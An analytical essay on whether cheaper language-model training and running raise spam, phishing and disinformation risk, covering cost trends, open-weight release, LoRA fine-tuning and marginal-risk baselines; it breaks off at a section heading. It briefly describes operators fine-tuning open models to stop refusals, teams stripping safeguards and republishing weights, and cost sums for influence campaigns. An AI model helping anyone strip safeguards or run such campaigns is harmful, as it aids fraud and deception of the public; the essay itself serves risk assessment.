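# Whether cheaper language models lead to more spam and misinformation, and how release practice responds

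## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict which words come next, so it can write text of its own. The most capable models are expensive to build, and many researchers work on building them for less. They often warn near the end of their papers that whatever makes a model cheaper for a university or a small company also makes it cheaper for spammers and propagandists.

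In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) studied a way of training small models to reason on a single machine with eight graphics chips. They see it as a benefit that universities and startups can train such models without a large computing cluster. They also give the usual warning that the same lower hardware requirements reduce costs for malicious actors, citing phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and mass misinformation. Their experiments covered mathematics, science questions and computer code, so the warning rests on general reasoning rather than their results. It may still be right, but it makes several claims in a sentence or two, and some of them could be true while others are false.

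### Building a model and getting access to it

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of developing a language model, when the model learns to predict text. Each time it predicts badly, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strengths of the connections inside it. A large model has billions of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining a general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Anyone who has one can run the model or continue training it from that point.

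Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model in this way on a smaller set of examples, to change what it does. It costs far less than pretraining, so people who want a model for a particular purpose usually start from one that someone else has already paid to pretrain. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023), a report by researchers at Georgetown University, Stanford and the AI company OpenAI, describes a 2022 case in which a researcher fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on posts from the message board 4chan and then posted more than 30,000 of its outputs there.

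A developer's choice of release method determines what outsiders can do with a finished model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download and run it, whether or not the code and training data are public too. The developer cannot recall it or watch what people do with it, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. With access through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on the developer's computers. Users send text over the internet and get text back, and the developer can monitor them or cut them off. Some arrangements fall in between. In 2022, Meta gave some outside researchers copies of a large model, but only after they signed a licence that banned certain uses.

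### Spam, misinformation, disinformation and influence operations

Warnings about misuse tend to run these together. They do overlap, but the awkward cases show where they come apart.

Spam is unsolicited bulk text that someone sends or posts for gain, such as scam emails, junk comments and pages made to catch search traffic. It does not have to be false. If someone has a model write ten thousand pages on how to descale a kettle and fills them with adverts to make money from search traffic, the pages are spam even if every one is accurate.

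Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a model whose training data ends before the pandemic will make up a plausible answer if someone asks it about COVID-19. A user who posts that answer in good faith spreads misinformation.

Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to mislead people. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) also uses intent to distinguish the two. The same sentence can therefore be either, depending on the intent of the person spreading it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed it. The people who planted the claim were spreading disinformation, but someone who believed it and repeated it twenty years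 later was spreading misinformation.

An influence operation is a covert, organised effort to shift opinion. Goldstein and colleagues call their definition "agnostic to the truth of the message", so a true story counts if fake accounts push it. They reproduce the most retweeted post from a campaign in Ghana backed by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for running fake accounts. The post linked to a video, described it as American police repeatedly tasing a Black man who was holding his baby, and added, "We're not safe in this country." Even if the video was genuine, the post was still part of an influence operation because it deceived readers about who was speaking.

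These distinctions matter because spammers and propagandists need different things. A spammer needs people to send money, give up a password or look at an advert, and loses money on a campaign that many people read but nobody acts on. A propagandist needs people to believe a message, or sometimes only to pay attention to it. Some operations try to persuade, some try to stir up people who already agree, and others merely try to distract. The quality of each message hardly matters for distraction, provided there are enough messages to draw people away from whatever the propagandist wants them to miss. Cheap, mediocre text could therefore be quite useful to some operators and nearly worthless to others.

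Investigators can in principle add up the money that spam and fraud bring in, although victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment. Disinformation's effect on beliefs is much harder to measure. Researchers usually use clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues consider an inadequate proxy for influence. Intelligence agencies also have a history of exaggerating the effects of their own operations for bureaucratic gain.

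Propaganda can take the form of spam even when nobody is selling anything. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on net neutrality, and much of what it received was repeated text with falsified details.

### The argument in five premises

The argument goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and at first withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It concluded from GPT-2 and earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video that technologies were "reducing the cost of generating fake content". The evidence was the quality of the model's writing. OpenAI had no record of misuse to cite because hardly anyone outside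 the company had used the model.

Applied to a paper that makes models cheaper, the full argument has five premises:

1. The method makes a capable model cheaper to build.
2. That cost was holding bad actors back.
3. Bad actors now get more or better text in front of people.
4. The text harms people.
5. How the authors publish can change this.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply that the method leads to harm. Premise 5 is that its developers can do something about that harm, and it could be false even if the first four premises were true.

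Premise 1, on the cost of building models, is the easiest to check, by comparing the price of training a model to a given standard before and after. But the warnings do not clearly distinguish the cost of training a model from the cost of running one. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) and *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) both mention spam, though they describe better ways of running existing models. *It's All Training* (2026), which does cut the cost of training small models, does not discuss harms in detail, on the grounds that its models are so limited.

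The argument depends most on premise 2, that cost was the obstacle. Settling it would take evidence about what operators spend their money on, what they have tried and abandoned, and whether new ones appear when prices drop. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, gave an early version of the premise when it said that many kinds of misuse "bottleneck on human beings to write sufficiently high quality text". That claim is about the labour of writing, not the price of training a model. A spammer who rents a model or downloads a free one never pays for pretraining, so cheaper pretraining affects that spammer only if it leads other people to offer better or cheaper models.

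Practitioners' reports are relevant but have the same gap. The trust-and-safety workers (people who deal with abuse on online services) interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describe lower barriers to entry and a wider range of bad actors. One describes scammers moving to open-source models as commercial chatbots added safeguards. This is first-hand testimony about ease of use and access, but it doesn't establish how much the cost of building models contributed.

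Some early evidence points the other way. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported that people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it found no code or documentation suggesting they had gone further. Smaller versions of the model were already free to download, so price cannot have been what stopped them. OpenAI added that GPT-2 still needed a lot of human oversight to produce consistently convincing messages. Models have improved enormously since then, so the finding is weak evidence about the present, but it does show that free access to a model does not always lead people to use it for spam or phishing.

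The right way to test premise 3, that more or better text reaches people, is to count the emails that get past filters, the posts that real users see, and the junk pages that turn up in search results. The number of texts a model has produced is a poor substitute. Goldstein and colleagues say a propagandist needs a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and a susceptible audience. A cheaper model helps with the first and perhaps the second, but it does much less for someone whose accounts the platforms keep deleting.

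Premise 4 requires evidence of financial losses, changed beliefs or behaviour, or damage to trust. The effect is occasionally clear, as in 2016, when the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, neither of which would have happened otherwise. In most cases it is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found good experimental evidence that AI-generated text can change what people believe, but limited evidence from outside the laboratory, and it described real-world manipulation with AI as documented but not yet widespread. It also cites theoretical work and simulations which suggest that the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuading people will limit the effect. A campaign can also do harm by damaging trust, since even one that investigators expose can leave people suspicious of genuine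 sources.

Assessing premise 5, on publication, requires comparing releases to see whether withholding a model delayed misuse and how soon other developers offered something as good. In its summary of the 2023 report, OpenAI expected propagandists to turn to open-source alternatives if the best models stayed private or behind APIs. If they do, one developer's restraint achieves less than it seems to, at least once a decent alternative exists.

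### What the 2023 report predicted

Goldstein and colleagues turned the general worry into specific forecasts that can be compared with later events. Their report grew out of a year of collaboration and an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy. It sorts the expected changes by the actors who run a campaign, their behaviour and the content they put out.

| | Prediction | Reason |
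|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, and more kinds of them | Propaganda costs less to generate, so more actors find it attractive |
| Actors | Propaganda-for-hire firms become more important | Firms that automate their writing may gain a competitive advantage |
| Behaviour | Campaigns grow in scale | Automated writing makes expansion easier |
| Behaviour | Existing tactics become more efficient | Expensive steps get cheaper, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others |
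| Behaviour | New tactics emerge | Models can write for a single reader in real time, for example as a chatbot |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | Models can make up for a propagandist's weak grasp of the target's language or culture |
| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Copied-and-pasted text often gives campaigns away, and a model can word every post differently |

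The prediction about actors depends heavily on premise 2. Part of the support for that premise is a study from October 2019, in which a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. Goldstein and colleagues infer that if one student can do this, political actors probably can too. That inference seems right about feasibility, but the study is not evidence that political actors had wanted to do this and found it too expensive.

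The argument that language models make campaigns harder to discover is more concrete. The Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, published articles under the names of invented journalists. It was exposed after these personas began to plagiarise one another and an editor at another publication asked questions. The Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers for its own front outlets, which also failed because the freelancers looked into who was employing them. A model that writes long articles in seconds removes the need to plagiarise or hire freelancers. But text that is harder to spot does not necessarily make a campaign harder to spot. The model does not hide everything else about the campaign, and the report itself predicts that detection systems will shift to other signals once repeated wording stops being useful.

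On credibility, the report cites a field experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics and equally often on others. GPT-3 therefore performed roughly as well as the students, which would be an improvement for propagandists who write poor English, but perhaps not for others.

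Goldstein and colleagues called the exercise "inherently speculative", noted that several of them worked for AI developers, and reserved high confidence for the judgement that language models would be useful for influence operations in some form. That is a fairly weak claim, since it would be correct even if propagandists everywhere adopted models, saved on writers' wages and reached no one new. Only one of the seven predictions, the one about credible and persuasive messages, concerns the effect on readers. Apart from a remark about personalised phishing emails, the report has no forecast for spam, which OpenAI's 2019 list had placed beside propaganda.

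## What exactly has become cheaper

Premise 1 is that a new method makes a capable model cheaper to build. Building and using a model involves four costs: pretraining it, adapting it to a particular job if needed, running it each time it writes something, and employing the skilled people all of this requires. These costs have fallen for different reasons and at different speeds, and a spammer pays only some of them.

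### Pretraining GPT-2, then and now

The best-documented fall is in the cost of reproducing GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest version, with about 1.5 billion weights, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. On January 29, 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that narrowly beat GPT-2's score on a set of tests, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. This took 3.04 hours and cost $73, at about $24 an hour. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

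Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and better software reduces the time they spend waiting for data from memory. The optimiser, the procedure that sets how far to adjust each weight after a bad prediction, has also improved. Karpathy used a recent one called Muon, which reaches a given quality in fewer steps. He also used better training text from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages chosen for their educational value, from which a model learns more per page.

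Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, tried to separate these effects for an earlier period, from 2019 to 2024, by the end of which Karpathy had cut the cost to $672. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware and about 3 to data and how developers use it. That leaves a factor of a little over 2 for keeping the chips busy. Some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so keeping the chips busy might have contributed almost nothing.

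Karpathy's runs use nanochat, a free software package for training small models, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* records each faster run.

| Date in 2026 | Training time | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 3.04 hours | $73 | First record |
| February 2 | 2.91 hours | $70 | Faster, less precise arithmetic |
| February 5 | 2.76 hours | $66 | More text per training step |
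| March 3 | 2.02 hours | $48 | A different collection of training text |
| March 9 | 1.80 hours | $43 | Changes that an AI agent found |

In March 2026, the latest record listed by the software vendor Apidog was 1.65 hours, or about $40. Chip rental has become more expensive, so these savings came from software and data. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices, driven by demand for AI services. By October, according to IntuitionLabs, the cloud company Lambda was charging $3.99 per chip-hour for an eight-chip machine, up from $2.99 in 2025. At that price, the 1.65-hour run would cost about $53 and the January run $97.

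### What the matching score shows

The score, called CORE, combines 22 tests of things like general knowledge, reasoning and reading. Guessing would score 0, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, so a match means that the new model does about as well on average, though it may do better on some tests and worse on others.

None of the tests measures whether a reader would find an email or a news article convincing, which is what a spammer or propagandist would care about. The score may also overstate the gains from better training text. Gundlach points out that earlier comparisons relied on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending to a passage, and that FineWeb-Edu may resemble HellaSwag more closely than GPT-2's training text did. HellaSwag is also one of the 22 tests in CORE.

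The score also varies between runs. Karpathy ran the March 3 version seven times with identical settings, and three runs scored below GPT-2, although the average was just above it. The March 9 version averaged 0.2690 over five runs, comfortably above GPT-2.

Both sums cover only the computing for one successful run. The $43,000 figure comes from a Reddit thread and a model card (the short document that describes a published model), not from OpenAI's accounts. The $73 leaves out the earlier experiments and the cost of the training text. The AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu by having Llama 3, a much larger model from Meta, grade pages for educational value. Karpathy's run therefore benefited from money Meta had already spent on Llama 3.

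### The cost of a strong model

GPT-2 was impressive in 2019, but it isn't a capable model by today's standards. In the nanochat documentation, Karpathy compares using the resulting model to "talking to a kindergartener". The cost of a model that people would choose to use matters more for premise 1.

Meta reported in 2023 that training its Llama 2 family of open-weight models took about 3.3 million chip-hours. At around $1.80 an hour, that is roughly $6 million of computing. If the GPT-2 trend of 2.5 times a year held for larger models, which is very uncertain, matching Llama 2 today would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2, in which contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. It warned that training a model of that size probably looks very different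 from training one with over 100 billion weights.

Developers rarely publish what current models cost to train, but the number of operations used in training allows a rough estimate. The research group Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Karpathy's January run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹, so Kimi K2.5 needed about 134,000 times as many. At the same price per operation, training it would cost about $10 million using January's rental rates and $13 million using October's. The real figure is probably higher, since thousands of chips working together are less efficient than eight, and the estimate leaves out salaries and failed runs.

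Kimi K3.1 Pro, currently the leading open-weight model, uses 104 billion weights per token, compared with 32 billion for K2.5. If Moonshot trained it on the same amount of text as K2.5, the computing would have cost $30 million to $40 million. So building one of the best open-weight models costs more than it did in 2023, even though a fixed level of performance gets much cheaper to reach.

### Adapting a model

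Ordinary fine-tuning needs a lot of memory because, for every weight it adjusts, the training software stores the weight, the direction in which to move it, and running averages from earlier steps. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100 GPU.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of added numbers. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids, or matrices. If W is one of these, LoRA replaces it with

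W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain only 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. Their product is still a full-sized grid, so it can change every entry of W, although only in fairly simple patterns. That is usually enough to teach a model a new style or task.

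The software now needs running averages only for the added numbers. The frozen weights take 2 bytes each, so the 7-billion-weight model needs about 14 gigabytes plus some working space. Quantisation stores each frozen weight less precisely, in 4 bits (half a byte), which brings the weights down to 3.5 gigabytes. The software converts them back to a more precise form for each calculation. In 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington combined the two methods and fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48-gigabyte chip. Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed more than 780 gigabytes.

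An operator could use further training to make a free model write like a particular group, or to stop it refusing certain requests. The method Ghosh and colleagues studied is also a form of further training, but a spammer probably has little use for the better mathematics answers it produces.

### Running a model

Companies that host models charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that prices for the cheapest class of models halve about every 1.1 years.

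Token prices can mislead because many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies the price by the number of tokens each model used to complete a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The paper attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

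Some of the improvement comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones, and some from models that need fewer tokens to reach an answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from a hard mathematics test. In April 2025, an OpenAI model used about 43 million tokens to get 27% of the problems right. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much.

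These averages combine prices that fell at very different rates, which matters for spam. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest-scoring group of models fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest-scoring group fell only 1.7-fold. Someone who wants junk comments doesn't need a model that can do graduate science, so the price decline they see may be closer to 1.7-fold. They can also save money by switching to a weaker model. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

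A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*, a comparison of large open-weight models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. Holding them takes at least 18 H100 chips, which together rent for about $72 an hour at Lambda's October price. A small operator would do better to pay a hosting company by the token or use a smaller model.

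### Skill and staff

Training a language model also takes less skill than it did, though this is harder to price. When Karpathy launched nanochat in October 2025, it had around 8,000 lines of code (Willison 2025, *nanochat*). A single script takes the user from raw text to a working chatbot. The user sets the model's size, and the software works out the other settings. Someone who can rent a machine and follow instructions can now train a model at GPT-2's level, which took a team of specialists in 2019.

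AI agents have also started to help with the research. An agent that experimented on a smaller model came up with all the changes behind the March 9 record. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that spent two weeks tuning the training of a small GPT-2. The better one cut the number of training steps to 2,930, compared with a human record of 2,990. For this 2% improvement, the two agents used about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars to rent.

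In July, METR (2026) compared the value for money of agents and people on this kind of task. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, it concluded that they beat people only on budgets below a threshold somewhere between $0 and $3,000. Newer agents have probably changed that threshold. These are small tasks with a clear score, so the results provide little evidence of how many engineers it takes to keep thousands of chips working for weeks.

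### Which savings a spammer would notice

The largest of these savings, in pretraining, would make little difference to a spammer. Far better weights than those of a $73 GPT-2-grade model are free to download, so a spammer has no reason to train one, even if the price falls to $40. Cheaper running matters to anyone who sends messages in bulk, and cheaper adapting matters to an operator who wants a particular voice or fewer refusals. Spammers mostly need to know how to use a chatbot or install a program that runs downloaded weights, which takes much less expertise than pretraining.

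How good the free weights are depends on how far they trail closed models, which developers offer only through their own services. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The gap used to be larger, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at nearly ten months around December 2024.

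Public benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models, since developers can tune their models to tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Even ten months is short compared with the seven years between GPT-2 and the models of 2026. The lag would matter to a spammer only if the job required a capability that the best closed models had gained in those months.

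### More developers, and copies of stronger models

However, cheaper pretraining could lead more developers to give models away. If a strong model costs $10 million, a limited number of companies can afford to release one. If it costs $100,000, many more groups can, and some of them will put less effort into safeguards.

The number of releases has grown. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, described a "Cambrian Explosion" of open-weight models in 2025 but found that adoption was concentrated on a few of them. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb had tracked by June 2026, only 23 beat every open model before them. The rest could still matter, because a spammer might prefer a smaller or less restricted model to one that scores higher. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offer most of the best deals at low and middle prices, which is where a bulk user would look.

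Methods can also spread from small models to large ones. The Muon optimiser came out of the contest METR studied, in which people competed to train a tiny model quickly. The developers of two leading open-weight models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. This is the best evidence that research on cheap training can reach spammers indirectly, but it doesn't show that either developer would have released a worse model, or none, without Muon.

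Distillation is another inexpensive way to get a good model. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, saves the answers, and fine-tunes a smaller model on them, so there is no need to pay people to write examples. Stanford's Alpaca, built this way in 2023, cost about $600. A developer who has the stronger model's weights can also train the smaller model to match the probabilities the stronger one assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the answer alone.

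Epoch AI considers heavily distilled models more brittle and thinks they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so their scores may overstate how well they handle unfamiliar work. An operator who can already use the stronger model has little reason to copy it, unless the volume is large enough for a smaller model's savings to cover the cost of making it, or the provider keeps closing the operator's accounts. Distillation probably matters more for the supply of free models. It lets developers release useful small models without paying for the stronger model's pretraining, and would still do so even if nobody published another method for making pretraining cheaper.

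## Marginal risk, or harm compared with what would happen anyway

If free models would keep coming anyway, one more paper on cheap pretraining may change very little. Researchers call the harm that a release does add its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the extent to which a release "counterfactually increases risk" beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. As a subtraction:

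marginal risk = expected harm if the authors publish − expected harm if they don't

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Marginal risk is the expected harm if a model is released minus the baseline, which is the expected harm if it is not. Nobody can observe the baseline once the model is released, so it is always an estimate.

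Uplift is a narrower measure of how much more one bad actor achieves with a tool than without it, for example 300 convincing messages an hour instead of 20. A tool that gives a spammer a lot of uplift can still add almost no risk if filters stop every message, and a little uplift can add quite a lot of risk if ten thousand spammers each get it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a method that doubles the frequency of a very rare scam may do less harm than one that makes a common scam 1% more frequent.

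### One method, four baselines

Suppose a group publishes a method that cuts the cost of a fine-tuning run from $200 to $100. An operator wants 100,000 short messages that sound like the residents of a particular town. At 100 tokens each, the messages total 10 million tokens, which cost $10 to generate with an open-weight model. Including one fine-tuning run, the whole job costs $110 with the new method, down from $210.

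The table compares this with four alternatives. All the prices are invented. A person takes three minutes to write a message, hired writers earn $5 an hour, and an API model costs $5 per million tokens.

| Baseline | What the operator would otherwise do | Cost | Apparent effect of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Write every message alone | 5,000 hours | Makes an impractical campaign possible |
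| Web search and hired writers | Look up local details and pay people to write | $25,000 | Saves $24,890 |
| API model | Pay a company by the token | $50 | Costs $60 more |
| Open weights already published | Fine-tune with the old method | $210 | Saves $100 |

The method looks like a major improvement over hiring writers, but it costs $60 more than using an API model. An operator would pay the difference only for something the API didn't offer, such as a better imitation of local speech or freedom from monitoring.

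But the operator could already have run the campaign for $210 using existing open weights. Nearly all of the saving over hired writers came from the people who built and released those earlier models. The new method itself saves only the remaining $100. That would change the decision only of an operator who expected to make between $110 and $210 from the campaign, since anyone who expected more would have gone ahead anyway. The saving grows if the operator trains many versions, reaching $5,000 with one for each of 50 towns.

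The other baselines are useful for other questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without language models, which it estimates from historical rates, case studies and incident reports. This makes sense for estimating the total risk that language models add. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uplift experiments usually compare a model with internet searches, but comparing it with other available models could be more useful for judging a single release.

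OpenAI made that kind of comparison when it assessed its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares them with closed models and with three open-weight models already available (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3). The paper covers severe risks such as biological weapons, but the same comparison would suit a paper on cheaper training.

### The six steps

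Arguments about misuse often leave out one side of the subtraction. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to prevent this by adapting threat modelling, a practice from computer security. They designed six steps for assessing open-weight models, which also work for a training method:

1. **Threat:** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who would do it and what resources they have.
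2. **Existing risk:** Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences:** Describe what already limits it, such as spam filters or laws, and how well that works.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk:** Find out what open models add to the existing risk and whether they get past the existing defences.
5. **Ease of defence:** Work out how defenders could respond to anything new, including with models of their own.
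6. **Assumptions:** State what the analysis takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which all publish open models. But following the steps doesn't always lead to a conclusion in favour of openness. The paper found considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people were already using to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. It also warned against assuming that closed models are safe, because API safeguards can fail.

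Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. For disinformation they chose Musser's 2023 model of what propagandists pay for text. Musser described the threat clearly, stated the main assumptions and gave evidence that language models make content cheaper, but did not establish how much demand there is for that content, whether the content influences anyone, or whether open models help propagandists evade existing defences. Musser also left out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining fake accounts. Hazell's 2023 paper on personalised phishing emails similarly did not analyse how well the protections in email services and operating systems work.

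Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but that it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk to society. It also can't show that open models don't increase that risk. The count of six out of seven doesn't measure the whole field, because Kapoor and colleagues picked only one study for each misuse and didn't require it to compare open models with anything else.

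Still, the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also found that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues made the same point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026). They work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

### Bulk spam and a state influence operation

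A spammer who sends a million emails about a fake investment might consider fine-tuning an open model to word each one differently. The spammer here is a person or small gang who wants money and has little to spend. The risk is already high without the model, because a spammer can send a million copies of one template and pay almost nothing for the writing. The main defence is the email filter, which can catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it.

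Cheaper text therefore matters mainly if it gets more emails past the filter. Suppose 10,000 of the template emails, or 1%, get through. If varied wording raises this to 20,000, or 2%, the spammer's income doubles too, assuming recipients respond at the same rate. That would be uplift from language models, but the old fine-tuning method would have provided it for another $100. To show marginal risk from the new method, researchers would need to find that more spammers started fine-tuning, or that they did it more often, after the price fell.

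Many spammers would probably never fine-tune a model themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish it for anyone to download. If a thousand spammers use that copy, the new method saves them ten cents each. Email providers can respond by training filters on the same model's output. All this assumes that wording affects whether a filter lets an email through, which researchers can test.

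A state influence operation differs at nearly every step. The threat is an agency that has a staff, a budget and months to prepare, and wants its employees to pass as locals in another country. Agencies such as the Internet Research Agency have already done this without language models. Platforms defend themselves by removing fake accounts, often because of how the accounts behave rather than what they post.

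The agency would hardly notice $100. It might value a model that imitates a particular community and runs on its own computers, where no API provider can monitor it, but open-weight models can already do both. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution probably costs disinformation operations far more than writing does. If writing takes up 10% of the budget and fine-tuning is a tenth of that, halving the cost of fine-tuning saves 0.5% of the budget.

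New defences would have to come mostly from the platforms. The 2025 safety report notes that governments cannot enforce a rule that open models watermark their text (mark it with a hidden statistical pattern), because users can remove the watermark. The assumption that distribution stays expensive is the most likely to go out of date. AI agents that can create and run convincing accounts would reduce that cost too, although this would result from more capable agents, not cheaper fine-tuning.

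### Small increments and a rising baseline

A hundred papers could each pass this test and together greatly change what spammers can afford. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looks acceptable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, gives an example in which ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, or about 10% in total. Compounded over a year, that would more than triple the risk. The post is about catastrophic risks, but the arithmetic applies to spam too.

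This has already happened in the fine-tuning example. No single paper brought the cost of the campaign down from $25,000 to $210, and each made little difference on its own. From here on, though, the objection is weaker. However many more papers halve the cost of fine-tuning, together they cannot save the operator more than $200 a run. Improvements in model capability have no such limit, so small ones deserve more concern than small price cuts to a step that is already cheap.

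Several contributions to a harm can also overlap so much that each seems to add nothing. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. Similarly, if a spammer needs only one good model and ten are free, withholding all ten might prevent some spam even though withholding any one of them would not.

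The baseline also rises with each release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. With the post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope".

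By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks for handling severe risks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these policies allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, so the least careful developer could set the standard for the others. Williams and colleagues compare this to an airline asking a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people, and they doubt the regulator would agree.

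Assessments of marginal risk should use both a current baseline and a fixed one. The current baseline shows what a particular paper changes, so that the paper isn't blamed for savings that were available before it was published. The fixed baseline shows whether total risk has become too high. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend, which is more than a single training paper can cover. That total should also account for improvements in defences, since filters have changed since 2023.

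### "Someone else will publish it"

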